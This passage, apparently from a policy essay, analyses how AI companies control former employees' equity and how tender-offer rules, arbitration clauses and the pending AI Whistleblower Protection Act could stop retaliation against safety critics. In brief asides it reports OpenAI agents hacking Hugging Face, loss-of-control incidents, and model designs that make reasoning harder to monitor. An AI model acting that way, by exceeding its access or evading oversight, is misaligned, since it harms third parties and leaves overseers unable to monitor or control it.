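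The SEC's all-holders rule requires a tender offer to be open to every holder of the class of shares, and a companion rule entitles each of them to the highest price paid to any other. Under the same body of law, if holders tender more shares than the buyer offered to purchase, the buyer must generally buy from each holder in proportion to the number they tendered. A company subject to these rules could not exclude a critic from the offer, and it would have great difficulty defending a $2 million cap for some holders and a $10 million cap for others.

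The SEC adopted the all-holders rule in 1986 in response to *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court let the oil company Unocal offer to buy shares from every stockholder except Mesa, which was trying to take it over.

But the rule generally applies only to companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC, and most private companies have not. A large company normally has to register once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. People who received their shares as pay usually do not count towards either number, so a company can have thousands of employee shareholders without becoming subject to the rule.

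*Unocal* therefore still matters for private Delaware corporations, because it shows that state law does not automatically require equal treatment in a tender offer. But the court required the company's response to be reasonable in relation to the threat, and a newspaper article is a far smaller threat than a hostile takeover. A critic excluded from an offer could argue that her exclusion was unreasonable, though she would have to sue to do so. In some cases, excluding her might also be unlawful retaliation.

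Congress could extend the all-holders rule to private companies. The SEC probably could not do so alone, because the provisions behind the rule concern registered companies and the agency's power over other tender offers is aimed at fraud and manipulation. No pending bill appears to propose doing so.

Copying the existing rule word for word would hurt employees, because investors own much more of these companies than staff do. Suppose investors offered $9 billion of shares alongside the staff's $1.2 billion. A buyer with $1 billion would buy 9.8% of the shares each holder offered, so staff would sell about $118 million instead of the $1 billion they could sell without investors in the sale. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by keeping its investors out of the sale, as Fortune reported. A better statute would require equal treatment among people who earned their equity by working. It could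 still allow companies to set conditions such as length of service.

The statute would also have to cover more than tender offers. The SEC has never defined the term, and courts look for features such as wide solicitation, fixed terms and a short deadline. A company that negotiates separately with a few holders may not be making a tender offer. For example, OpenAI's separate deals for people at competitors were not part of the official tender.

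A company might respond to such a statute by arranging fewer sales, which would leave critics and everyone else with less cash. This is a serious risk at a small start-up that can barely justify the legal costs, but much less likely at a company that relies on these sales to keep its researchers.

### An independent administrator

A company could also bind itself to equal treatment and have an outsider apply it. No AI company appears to have done this. Specialist firms already handle the paperwork for many private sales, but they work on the company's instructions.

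Sixty days before the offer opens, the company sends its criteria for who may sell to every current and former employee who holds equity. Each criterion has to depend on a fact in the company's records, such as the date of a grant. The company could not use compliance with policies "as determined by OpenAI" as a criterion.

The firm that keeps the equity records then gives the administrator a list with code numbers in place of names. The list shows each person's vested units, grant dates and employment dates, but nothing about what she has said or signed. The administrator works out who qualifies, applies the caps and calculates any cutback.

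If the administrator rejects or reduces an order, it gives the holder written reasons, including the criterion it applied and its arithmetic. The holder has five business days to appeal to a second outsider, who must decide within another five. The buyer sets aside 2% of its money for successful appeals ($20 million in the cutback example), so the administrator can correct one order without reopening the others.

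After the sale, an auditor who can see the names repeats the calculation and looks for holders missing from the list, because an administrator who sees only code numbers would not notice if the company left someone off. The auditor also compares people who signed exit releases with people who refused, and publishes the totals.

The code numbers will not hide everyone's identity. About 400 people qualified for the SoftBank sale, and in a group that small, a start date and a large holding may identify a well-known researcher. Strict criteria reduce the harm because an administrator who recognises a critic still has no discretion over whether she may sell.

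A company that wants to protect its confidential papers needs to treat holders who work for competitors separately. It could tell a second reviewer only the name of a holder's new employer. If that employer is a competitor, the holder could still sell at the same price and up to the same limit as other holders, but she would see less of the confidential material. Lawyers would have to check how much the company could withhold, because securities law restricts a seller's ability to waive her protection against misleading omissions.

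### How a company could get around the administrator

An administrator cannot force a company to hold a sale, so the company could cancel one to keep a critic from selling. But cancelling OpenAI's October 2025 sale would have denied payouts to about 600 people, including many the company wanted to keep. A company would therefore be more likely to cancel a sale and restart it a month later under new criteria. The contract can prevent this by requiring any sale in the following year to use the original criteria.

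A company that must give 60 days' notice could still write a criterion to exclude one person. For example, a two-year service requirement would look ordinary but exclude a critic who left after 23 months. The contract could provide that anyone who qualifies for one sale remains qualified for later ones, and the company could protect that term with the same amendment lock as its other covenants. But a critic who has never qualified could still be excluded, because a company needs some freedom to set criteria for its first sale.

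The company will probably choose and pay the administrator. An administrator that hopes to have its contract renewed next year has a reason to interpret unclear criteria in the company's favour. A five-year appointment, with removal only for serious misconduct, would weaken that incentive. An arbitration body could also choose the administrator from a list of qualified firms. Clear criteria would reduce bias more than either measure, because they leave the administrator fewer questions to interpret.

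Invitation-only sales are a more serious problem, because the administrator controls only the sales the contract covers. A company could run a small tender offer under fair rules while letting favoured employees sell much more in private deals. OpenAI has already used more than one channel at a time. Fortune reported that SoftBank bought $1 billion of employee shares in 2025 in a deal separate from the $6.6 billion sale, though nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI used the SoftBank deal to reward loyalty.

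The contract would therefore have to cover every purchase of staff equity that the company arranges, funds or approves. Companies would resist, since their right to refuse consent also keeps unwelcome investors out. They could keep that power if the company decided which buyers are acceptable and the administrator decided which holders may sell to them.

### How far a stock-market listing helps

After a company lists its shares, shareholders can eventually sell through a broker and no longer need company-run sales. Existing holders, including Anthropic's, usually first have to wait out a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing.

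Anthropic's lock-up uses fixed criteria like those an independent administrator would apply. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that the first releases cover current and former employees together, on dates in the prospectus. After the first trading day, more shares can be sold on the 27th, 48th, 62nd and 76th days after the prospectus, and later releases follow the company's financial results. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* gives 15 December as the next date. None of the reported conditions depends on what a former employee has said about the company.

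Current staff may have less freedom than former staff. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the minimum the SEC requires. The policy is meant to prevent insider trading, so there is less reason to apply it to someone who left a year ago.

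Some discretion over who may sell remains after a company goes public. Lock-up agreements commonly let the banks that manage the offering release particular holders early, which gives a company a chance to ask for favours. Securities rules can also delay sales. Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model text for a prospectus, explains that people who received shares under Rule 701, an exemption that private companies use to pay staff in equity, must wait 90 days after the prospectus before selling under that rule. A company can also be slow with the paperwork that lifts the restrictions on one person's shares. Even a short delay can be costly. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% above their issue price on the first day and fell by as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning.

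OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. When an interviewer asked in November 2026 whether the company would be ready to list in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, replied "I think so", according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). If OpenAI listed in mid-2027 with a 180-day lock-up, some holders could not sell freely until about the end of that year. Employees cannot demand an earlier listing because the company and its investors choose the date.

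## Exceptions for misconduct and confidential information

If a company promised never to take back vested equity, the promise would protect an engineer who sold its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to a competitor. Few companies would agree to that, so a realistic guarantee needs exceptions for misconduct and leaks. But the company usually writes the rules on confidential information, investigates suspected breaches and decides whether one occurred. If it can take back an employee's equity for a breach, the exception can restore most of the power the company gave up.

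### Four kinds of speech

An exception for breaches of confidentiality can cover very different acts. In this table, a hypothetical researcher has left a company that is testing an unreleased model.

| What she does | Example | Should a guarantee protect her equity? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the company using public facts | She writes that its published safety report leaves out an obvious test | Yes |
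| Gives an opinion informed by inside knowledge | She tells an interviewer that she worked there and doesn't trust its testing | Yes, unless the opinion reveals a specific secret |
| Discloses confidential safety information | She reveals that the new model failed a test and that the company will release it anyway | It depends on who receives the information |
| Discloses trade secrets or dangerous technical detail | She reveals how the company trained the model, or how to make it help with a biological weapon | Only if she reports in confidence to officials or a lawyer |

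Companies can rightly object that an insider's opinion does damage because listeners assume that hidden facts support it. But that assumption is also why the public wants to hear the opinion. A confidentiality agreement protects facts rather than reputation, so a workable test is whether listeners learn a specific non-public fact. Some companies already tolerate critical opinions from insiders. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

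People disagree most about confidential safety information. The 2024 open letter on a right to warn, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies not to punish staff who make such information public after other channels have failed. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, takes a narrower view. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as saying that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. The letter's signatories doubted that companies and regulators would act on a private warning. Bullock's position makes more sense if officials are competent to receive such warnings.

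There is more agreement about trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because a company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Such a law could also help criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability.

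### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They are immune from criminal and civil liability for the disclosure under federal and state trade-secret law.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or safety organisations, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a company releasing a model after its own tests show that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. That example predates California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A release that breaches the company's own framework may now be a violation that an employee can report.

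Even an employee who qualifies may first have to defend a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee had given company documents to his lawyer, and the company sued him. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at the outset because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions.

Immunity from liability under trade-secret law may not protect an employee's equity. A company that cancels her units under a contract can argue that it is applying the contract, not holding her liable under that law. Anti-retaliation laws may help her, but a guarantee should expressly bar the company from taking equity because of a report the immunity covers.

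### Termination for cause

Most American employees work at will, so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason. However, it may need cause to take equity that they would otherwise keep. Termination for cause is dismissal for misconduct that a contract describes, such as fraud, a serious crime or a major breach of confidentiality.

Employees with vested stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, often have about three months to use them after an ordinary departure but lose them immediately if they are dismissed for cause. Plans vary more in how they treat vested shares and units. Many let the employee keep them. Others let the company buy them back at the lower of their market value and what the employee paid, which may be nothing. Some cancel them, as happened to Alan Doorly at North American Fire.

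Much depends on how the plan defines cause. If the definition includes any violation of company policy, the company can widen it by writing a new policy. Some plans also let the board decide, after an employee resigns, that it could have dismissed her for cause, so resigning does not always protect her equity.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times. The team found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed all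 three about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The investigation followed a press report that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. The researchers had raised concerns inside the company about such designs, which could make models harder to understand and control. A statement about a model's design can therefore be both a safety warning and a valuable trade secret.

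OpenAI says the three researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company describes a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

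The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he said he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

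Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. He calls the dismissals "pretextual". Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something else Wang did, but it has not said what.

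The lack of written reasons and the researchers' prominence as critics make a pretext plausible. OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence, because employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. Mowshowitz acknowledges this despite his criticism of the company. Both accounts could also be partly true. A company might find a real breach and punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance.

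On 8 October the researchers published a letter asking OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that their outside contacts had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

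Twenty House Democrats then asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The three researchers objected that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide information. California also sued OpenAI that month over what ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. An employee with confidential evidence about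 one of these incidents now has an obvious official to report it to.

No one has publicly reported that OpenAI cancelled or restricted the three researchers' vested equity. But under ordinary rules, dismissal can still affect whether someone can sell shares. Balesni and Korbak joined no earlier than 2025, so neither had worked there for two years when they were dismissed. If OpenAI kept the two-year service rule that Fortune reported for its 2025 sale, the two could not sell in later tender offers, whatever the reason for their dismissal.

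As this case shows, an equity plan that allowed cancellation for mishandling sensitive information would depend heavily on the company's own finding. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whose account is right, but under such a plan OpenAI could use the finding that ended the researchers' jobs to cancel their equity as well.

### Ways to narrow the exception

A company can reduce its discretion by replacing general terms such as "misconduct" with a closed list of causes. The list might contain theft, fraud and knowingly disclosing a trade secret to someone with no right to receive it. It should leave out policy violations, breaches of trust and harm to the company's reputation. The company cannot foresee every kind of betrayal, but it could still dismiss or sue someone for conduct that was not on the list.

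The company also needs to define who has a right to receive information. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a partial model. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures". Employees can apply such a rule before they speak, but it keeps METR from learning about the kind of designs that worried the OpenAI researchers.

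The guarantee could require a court or arbitrator to find that an employee did something on the closed list of exceptions before they lose any equity. An independent fact-finder bound by confidentiality can read the relevant messages and compare them with the company's policy, so the company can prove its case without publishing its secrets. Arbitration is usually faster than court but keeps the evidence from the public. The employee should have an equal say in choosing the arbitrator, and the company should pay the fees.

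The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. For example, it may be impossible to tell whether disappearing messages contained confidential information. Their absence counts against the employee if she must prove her innocence, but if the company must prove a disclosure, it needs other evidence. Companies may object that putting the burden on them encourages employees to delete records, and a fact-finder could reasonably treat deliberate deletion during an investigation as evidence of a breach. But Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic security practice, so their use alone proves little.

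The most important choice may be between forfeiture and damages. Forfeiture takes whatever equity the employee holds, so the same leak costs a long-serving researcher much more than a recent recruit. Damages depend on the loss the company can prove. Trade-secret law already lets companies recover their losses and any profit the employee made, and a court can add up to twice that amount for wilful and malicious conduct. A company with these remedies has little need for forfeiture, except as a deterrent.

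Companies may worry that an employee will sell her equity and spend the money before the company wins its claim. Escrow, in which an independent party holds property until a dispute ends, addresses that concern. But it could become a punishment, because a holder whose equity is in escrow for two years may miss several tender offers. The agreement should therefore require an arbitrator to confirm that the company has a credible claim before escrow begins. It should also limit the escrow to the amount in dispute, set a deadline for ending it, and let the holder sell the equity while the escrow agent keeps the proceeds.

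### One case under two clauses

Suppose the hypothetical former employee, who has 10,000 vested units worth $300 each, publishes an article, based on public reports, in which she calls her former company's safety testing careless. The company then searches her old work account and finds that, before leaving, she emailed a test summary to a researcher at an outside safety organisation. One page of the summary described a secret training method. She says she thought the company had cleared the researcher to see it. The company estimates its loss at $60,000, mostly the cost of a security review.

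Under this broad clause, she could lose everything:

> The Company may cancel Vested Equity if it determines, in its sole discretion, that the Holder has breached any policy on confidential information or acted against the Company's interests.

The company decides that she breached its policy and cancels all her units. She loses $3 million, 50 times the loss the company claims, and must bring a case to get it back. She can point out that the company searched her account only after the article appeared. But the company can reply that it found a real breach, and it may not have to show that the penalty was reasonable. If a tender offer opens while the case is pending, she will have no units to sell.

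A narrower clause, also an illustration, could read:

> 1. The Company may recover from Vested Equity only a loss that an arbitrator finds the Holder caused by theft, by fraud, or by disclosing a trade secret or dangerous technical detail to someone the Holder knew had no right to receive it.
> 2. Public officials, the Holder's lawyer, the Company's directors and outside assessors the Company has approved have a right to receive such information in confidence.
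> 3. The Company must prove both the disclosure and the loss. Once the arbitrator has found the claim credible, an independent agent may hold, for no more than six months, equity worth up to the loss claimed. The Holder may sell that equity if the agent holds the proceeds in its place.

Paragraph 2 is broader than the federal immunity because it also protects reports about dangers that break no law.

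If the arbitrator finds the claim credible, the agent holds 200 units, worth $60,000. The employee keeps control of the other 9,800 and can sell 2,000 of them in the next tender offer for $600,000. The arbitrator reads the email and considers whether she knew that the recipient had no right to see the method. She keeps all her equity unless the company proves that she knew, in which case she pays the loss it proves, up to $60,000. Nobody has to establish whether the article prompted the search, because finding a breach gives the company no extra power over her equity.

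The clause would not protect an employee who stole confidential information. If she had sold the method to a competitor and caused a $5 million loss, the agent could hold all her units, and the company could sue her for the remaining $2 million.

The narrow clause works less well if she publishes instructions for misusing a model. The public might face a serious danger while the company suffers almost no financial loss, so damages would be a weak deterrent. The company could add a term requiring her to pay a fixed sum if she knowingly publishes such instructions, but an arbitrator would need technical experts to judge whether they were dangerous. Without those experts, the company could call an embarrassing test result dangerous and use the exception against a critic.

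## Laws against retaliation and the problem of lost equity

Promises, covenants and independent administrators all depend on a company agreeing to limit itself, but a statute applies without the company's agreement. The usual statute is an anti-retaliation law, which gives a remedy to someone whose employer punishes her for a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law protects because of its content and recipient. Legislators wrote most of these laws with dismissed employees in mind, whose main loss is salary. A former AI researcher may lose no salary but be unable to sell equity worth millions of dollars.

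### How a claim runs

Suppose the former employee with 10,000 vested units tells a Senate committee that her old company released a model it knew was dangerous. Four months later, the company leaves her out of a tender offer in which other holders each sell 2,000 units at $300 per unit. Under a typical American anti-retaliation law, her claim would have five parts.

1. Protected disclosure. She shows that she reported something the statute covers to someone the statute names. She usually needs only a reasonable belief that it was true, so she can win even if the model turns out to be safe.
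2. Adverse action. She shows that the company did something to her that the statute forbids. Dismissal always qualifies, but exclusion from a share sale may not.
3. Causation. She connects the action to her report. Many federal laws ask only whether the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision.
4. Defence. The company can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing if she had never made the report.
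5. Remedy. A court or agency decides what the company must give her.

Causation is often the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, because the company holds most of the evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

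The contributing-factor standard makes retaliation easier to prove. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a whistleblower at a bank did not have to prove that his employer meant to retaliate. He had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, and the bank then had to justify the dismissal. The ruling came 12 years after the bank dismissed him.

Few federal laws would cover the hypothetical employee's report. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private-sector employees generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees should be able to use it now that the company is publicly traded, but a warning about a dangerous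 model is not necessarily a report of fraud.

### Who may report what, and to whom

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), a bill pending in the U.S. Senate, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The House version is H.R.3460.

The Senate bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the bill with California's SB 53, notes that it is not limited to AI laboratories. The bill defines an "employer" as anyone, including a company's officers and agents, who pays a person for work. A separate holding company, like the ones through which OpenAI's staff held their units, might deny that it pays anybody. This may not protect the main company, because the bill forbids retaliation "directly or indirectly".

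The bill covers reports about two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" when AI poses a serious and identifiable danger to the public's safety or health, or to national security.

The second half of the definition of an AI violation matters most for safety researchers, since many of the dangers that worry them break no law. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object to its wording about whether the company responded appropriately. A whistleblower might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could claim that almost any response was adequate. Gitau, Sayidali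 and colleagues would instead protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. This seems right, although the bill's reasonable-belief test should reduce the problem somewhat.

An employee can take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a congressional committee. Inside the company, she can take it to a supervisor or to someone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The list leaves out journalists, the public and outside safety organisations.

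Advocates of stronger protection disagree about whether to extend it to public disclosures. Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, would protect a public warning if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), published the same month, advised against protecting public disclosures because no American law had done so. Ganz and Koch also worked on the first paper, so the difference may have more to do with what Congress would pass than with the merits.

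### Does the bill reach vested equity?

The bill does not mention equity. It forbids an employer to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone, or to discriminate against her in any other manner, in the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment". The word "post-employment" may help former employees, because most of the powers over their equity last long after they leave.

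Cancellation is the easiest case. If a company cancels a former employee's vested units because she wrote to a senator, it takes away pay that she earned while employed and held under terms that apply after she left. A court would probably treat this as discrimination in post-employment terms. Forced redemption at a low price should count as discrimination for the same reason.

Exclusion from a tender offer is harder to challenge. The company could argue that a share sale is a matter between a corporation and its investors, and that she had no right to take part. The best reply comes from *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984), a sex-discrimination case about promotion to partner at a law firm. The Supreme Court reasoned that an employer may be free to withhold a benefit from everyone, but if the benefit is part of the employment relationship, the employer may not distribute it in a discriminatory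 way. Tender offers look much more like an employment benefit than an ordinary investment, because OpenAI has used length of service to decide who may sell and companies use these sales to retain staff. But no court appears to have applied this reasoning to a tender offer at a private AI company.

A lower cap raises the same question, though the company has an easier defence. If it let every former employee sell $2 million and every current employee $10 million, it could show that her report made no difference. She would have a strong case if it capped her at 200 units and similar former employees at 2,000. Under the bill, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the lower cap. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have set the same cap anyway, and a general remark about the buyer's limited budget probably wouldn't be enough. She would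 be much better off than under contract law, where she has to prove the company's motive herself.

However, the list of recipients creates a strange defence, in which the company can win by showing that it punishes public criticism. Suppose she writes to the Senate committee and also publishes a critical newspaper article. The company could say that it excluded her because of the article, which the bill does not protect. It would win if it proved that the article alone would have led to the same decision.

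The bill would also have done little for Kokotajlo. He put his equity at risk by refusing to promise silence, but the bill protects people who provide information or help with an investigation. Even if he had earlier raised a covered danger with his supervisor, OpenAI could have answered that it asked every departing employee to sign the same papers and would have cancelled the units of anyone who refused.

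### Contracts that try to remove the protection

The U.S. Senate bill has an anti-waiver clause, under which no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" can remove the rights the bill gives. An employee who signed a general release on leaving could therefore still bring a claim for later retaliation, and an equity plan that gives the company "sole and absolute discretion" over sales could not make retaliation lawful. The clause also stops a company from sending an employee to private arbitration before she can use the bill's procedure.

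The clause protects only the rights that the bill creates. A company that signed a non-disparagement agreement with her could not enforce it to punish her for her letter to the Senate committee, but it would still apply to the newspaper article. AIWI and CARMA also want to forbid employers from using such agreements to impede disclosures.

An employee with a good claim could still lose it by filing late. She must first complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for a court action, or three from when she learned or should have learned the important facts. But for the department's stage it uses the procedure of an aviation-safety law that gives people only 90 days to file a complaint. If that limit applies, someone who discovers after a year that her former colleagues sold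 shares without her might already be too late. Congress could avoid this by setting a longer limit for the first complaint in the bill.

### Where the bills stand

S.1792 is still a bill, under the jurisdiction of the Senate's health and labour committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) described it as still pending on 5 November.

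The annual defence bill may offer a better route, because Congress passes one every year. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to it, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S.1792 already covered them. It is unclear whether the final bill will include the amendment. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of Congress spent November pressing for chip export controls in that bill.

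The third vehicle is the Great American AI Act, which also contained whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. They said they wanted comments before introducing it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They later divided the draft, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte hoped would get a hearing in November. He also said Congress could recombine the pieces for a vote in December. It is not clear which piece, if any, now contains the whistleblower protections.

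The package would also override some state AI laws for three years. Trahan's office said the package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress displaced the protections in those laws without including the federal ones, employees could have less protection than they do now.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Grassley's party will no longer control the Senate's timetable. The bill has had Democratic co-sponsors from the start, and someone could easily reintroduce it.

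### Double back pay for someone paid in equity

An employee who won under S.1792 could get her job back, twice her back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, her legal costs and "any other appropriate remedy". This is generous for someone who earns mostly salary, but how much it would help an AI researcher depends on whether "back pay" includes lost equity.

In a new version of the example, the holder still works at the company. She earns a salary of $300,000 a year, and 2,000 units vest each year, worth $600,000 at $300 each. The company dismisses her for reporting a danger to Congress, and she wins a judgment 18 months later. By then she has missed $450,000 in salary and 3,000 units worth $900,000.

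If back pay means salary alone, doubling it gives her $900,000. If it includes equity, doubling the combined $1.35 million gives her $2.7 million. Even after doubling, the smaller award is less than the $1.35 million she would have received by keeping quiet. The example ignores earnings from another job, which courts usually deduct.

Neither figure covers the 10,000 units that had vested before her dismissal, which are worth $3 million on paper. If the company refuses to let her sell them, she still owns them and so has no lost pay to double. A researcher who resigned voluntarily and then reported the danger is in a worse position, because she has no lost salary or vesting to double either. She would have to rely on compensation for other losses and on the remedy the bill leaves open.

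Gitau and colleagues think the current text probably lets an employee recover lost vested equity and include unvested equity in her damages. But they call the case law thin and contested, and note that courts have described such damages as speculative. They also mention *Shah v. Skillz*, the California ruling that stock options are not wages.

That ruling interprets California's Labor Code, so it does not decide what "back pay" means in a federal statute. It also concerns options, which may prove worthless if the share price does not rise, rather than restricted shares, which counted as wages in *Schachter*. A company would probably still cite *Shah* against an employee who claimed doubled equity, and she would have to persuade a federal judge that Congress meant "back pay" more broadly.

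### What a private share is worth

A court that agrees to count lost equity must still value it. A public company's shares have a market price every trading day, but a private company's shares are priced only occasionally, in tender offers and funding rounds. The price in a funding round may overstate the value of an employee's ordinary shares, because investors often buy preferred shares that repay them first if the company fails. Tender offer prices are a closer guide, since employees sell in these offers, but the most recent one may be a year old.

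The date on which a court values lost equity can affect the award more than the valuation method does. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in late 2024 and at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, about eight times as much. An employee dismissed at the first date and compensated at the second could claim very different sums depending on which valuation the court used. The company would argue that she might have left or sold her shares early and missed the increase.

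In the example, the judge could choose any of the values below for each of the 3,000 units the employee would have earned. All the figures are invented.

| Value the court uses | Lost equity | Double back pay, including salary |
|---|---|---|
| None, because equity does not count | $0 | $900,000 |
| $150, after the price has fallen by the date of judgment | $450,000 | $1,800,000 |
| $210, the tender price less 30% because she could not sell freely | $630,000 | $2,160,000 |
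| $300, the tender price when the company dismissed her | $900,000 | $2,700,000 |
| $450, after the price has risen by the date of judgment | $1,350,000 | $3,600,000 |

The company's experts could argue for the third row while hers argued for the last. The discount for lack of a market seems particularly unfair if the company decides when staff may sell, because its control over sales would then reduce what it owes. The two sides may also dispute whether she was owed anything. If her restricted stock units vest fully only when the company lists, the company can argue that 18 more months of work would have given her no shares yet.

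Uncertainty about the amount of a loss should not usually defeat a claim. Once an employee proves that she suffered a loss, American courts often accept a reasonable estimate of its size and resolve doubts the wrongdoer created against it. A missed tender offer is fairly easy to value. Everyone else sold at $300 a unit, so 2,000 units would have brought her $600,000.

### The AIWI and CARMA proposals

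The July 2026 proposals would change the bill's remedies in four ways that matter for equity. None of them is law.

The first would rewrite the back-pay provision to include "equity or equity-like compensation". Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it from equity. They also suggest that accelerated vesting, which would give an employee equity she had not yet earned, could compensate her for future pay. In the worked example, the rewritten provision should secure close to the $2.7 million award, although it does not specify which date or price to use. It would not help with units that have already vested.

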